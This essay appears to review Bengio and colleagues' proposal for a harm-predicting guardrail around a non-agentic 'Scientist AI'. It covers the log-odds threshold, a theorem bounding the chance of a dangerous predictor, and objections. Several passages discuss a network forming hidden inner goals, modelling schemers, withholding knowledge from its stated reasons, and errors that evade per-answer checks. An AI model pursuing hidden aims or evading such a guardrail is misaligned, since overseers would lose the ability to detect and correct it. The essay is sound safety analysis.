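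Suppose the probability of harm is 2% if the system answers and 1% if it doesn't. The log-odds are −3.89 and −4.60, so the excess is 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would block the answer and a threshold of 1 would allow it.

An excess of 0.70 means the odds of harm have doubled. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 67% both give this excess, though the first adds one percentage point of risk and the second adds 17. Whoever sets the threshold has to accept treating these cases alike. Bengio and colleagues set a minimum for very small probabilities, which keeps the log-odds finite and could also stop the rule from reacting when a negligible risk doubles.

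The rule assumes that silence is the cautious choice. If a nurse asks whether a patient's symptoms need urgent treatment, withholding the answer could be more dangerous than giving it. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis.

An accurate filter based on approval would let through a flattering description of early discharge. This guardrail should block the plan if patients would suffer, because its harm predictor is meant to avoid learning what people want to hear. It would not flag a plan that offends people without hurting them, such as naming a maternity ward after a baby formula company.

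The drawback is that somebody has to define the harm, whereas an approval model learns from the record what people care about. Bengio and colleagues call choosing the right harm a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition able to withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve AI alignment by itself. They can accept an imperfect definition because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and training doesn't optimise the predictor to satisfy it.

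### What the theorem bounds

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In the theorem, a predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail for a whole deployment raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that withholds every answer. At every point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

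The proof takes only a few lines, because the bound follows almost directly from the definitions. How much the bound guarantees depends almost entirely on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but don't prove it.

They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, they say a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of 100 users. If a random predictor had an independent 1% chance of making each mistake, its chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call the figure illustrative and say the theorem doesn't assume independence.

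That figure, however, depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. If one learned flaw, such as rating every gently worded message as safe, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the probability could be close to 1% again. An inner goal of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues describe would be such a flaw, because one objective would coordinate every answer. Bengio and colleagues reply that whatever causes the mistakes, the pattern must still be rare among predictors with the same loss. They concede in an appendix that the estimate can fail if the harmful mistakes lie in directions where predictors can vary a great deal with little increase in loss.

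They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Any concentration on them would have to come from an accidental link with something that training does reward, such as coherence. But according to Hubinger and colleagues, training produces an inner search because searching helps with the task, and this can happen without any reward for consequences. The search wouldn't necessarily aim at harm, but removing the reward for consequences is not enough to show that C is small.

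### Assumptions and limits

The safety case also assumes that the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the probability of harm starts at 1%, and each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of harm. Every answer passes its own check, but if these increases add up, the probability of harm after 50 answers is 60%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real deployment would have to establish how the individual risks combine, and suggest a total risk budget for the whole period.

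They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the choice of data, and that the step separating claims from facts works. Their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing. Whether a system meets the formal definition of consequence-invariance is difficult to verify from its behaviour, and they leave the definition's exact relation to the plain rule for later work.

The theorem covers only danger that arises from the predictor's own hidden aims. It doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, or people who misuse a sound predictor. Bengio and colleagues measure safety by expectations under the posterior, so a hazard the data don't reveal could go unnoticed. They also leave out questions designed to trick the system, several predictors interacting, and agents that use the predictor as a component.

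Another open problem, called *eliciting latent knowledge*, is whether a system's answers reflect everything it has worked out internally. The design partly addresses this by having the system state its reasons as sentences. The predictor scores each sentence for truth, and these scores affect the final answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could still contain information it never puts into sentences.

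### Objections and evidence

Ngo's doubt about short-sighted training applies to this design too. A predictor that forecasts how a scheming person would behave has to represent schemes, so it already contains the knowledge needed for scheming. Bengio and colleagues answer that the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If there were evidence of a hidden schemer, an honest predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply is sound for the ideal posterior, but a real network only approximates that posterior.

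Branwen's argument that agents learn faster than tools is harder to answer. In the Scientist AI, the scaffold can search databases and run tools, but only to improve the answer to the current question. The predictor gets no reward for what its queries do to the world. Bengio and colleagues say that training the predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. A company that valued accuracy above everything else might accept that pressure.

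Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, but they propose training predictors from many random starting points, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, though finding none would not prove it.

The closest experimental evidence is MONA's camera test, which supports the general idea that taking the consequences out of the training signal removes much of the steering. But the agents in that test had to act rather than predict.
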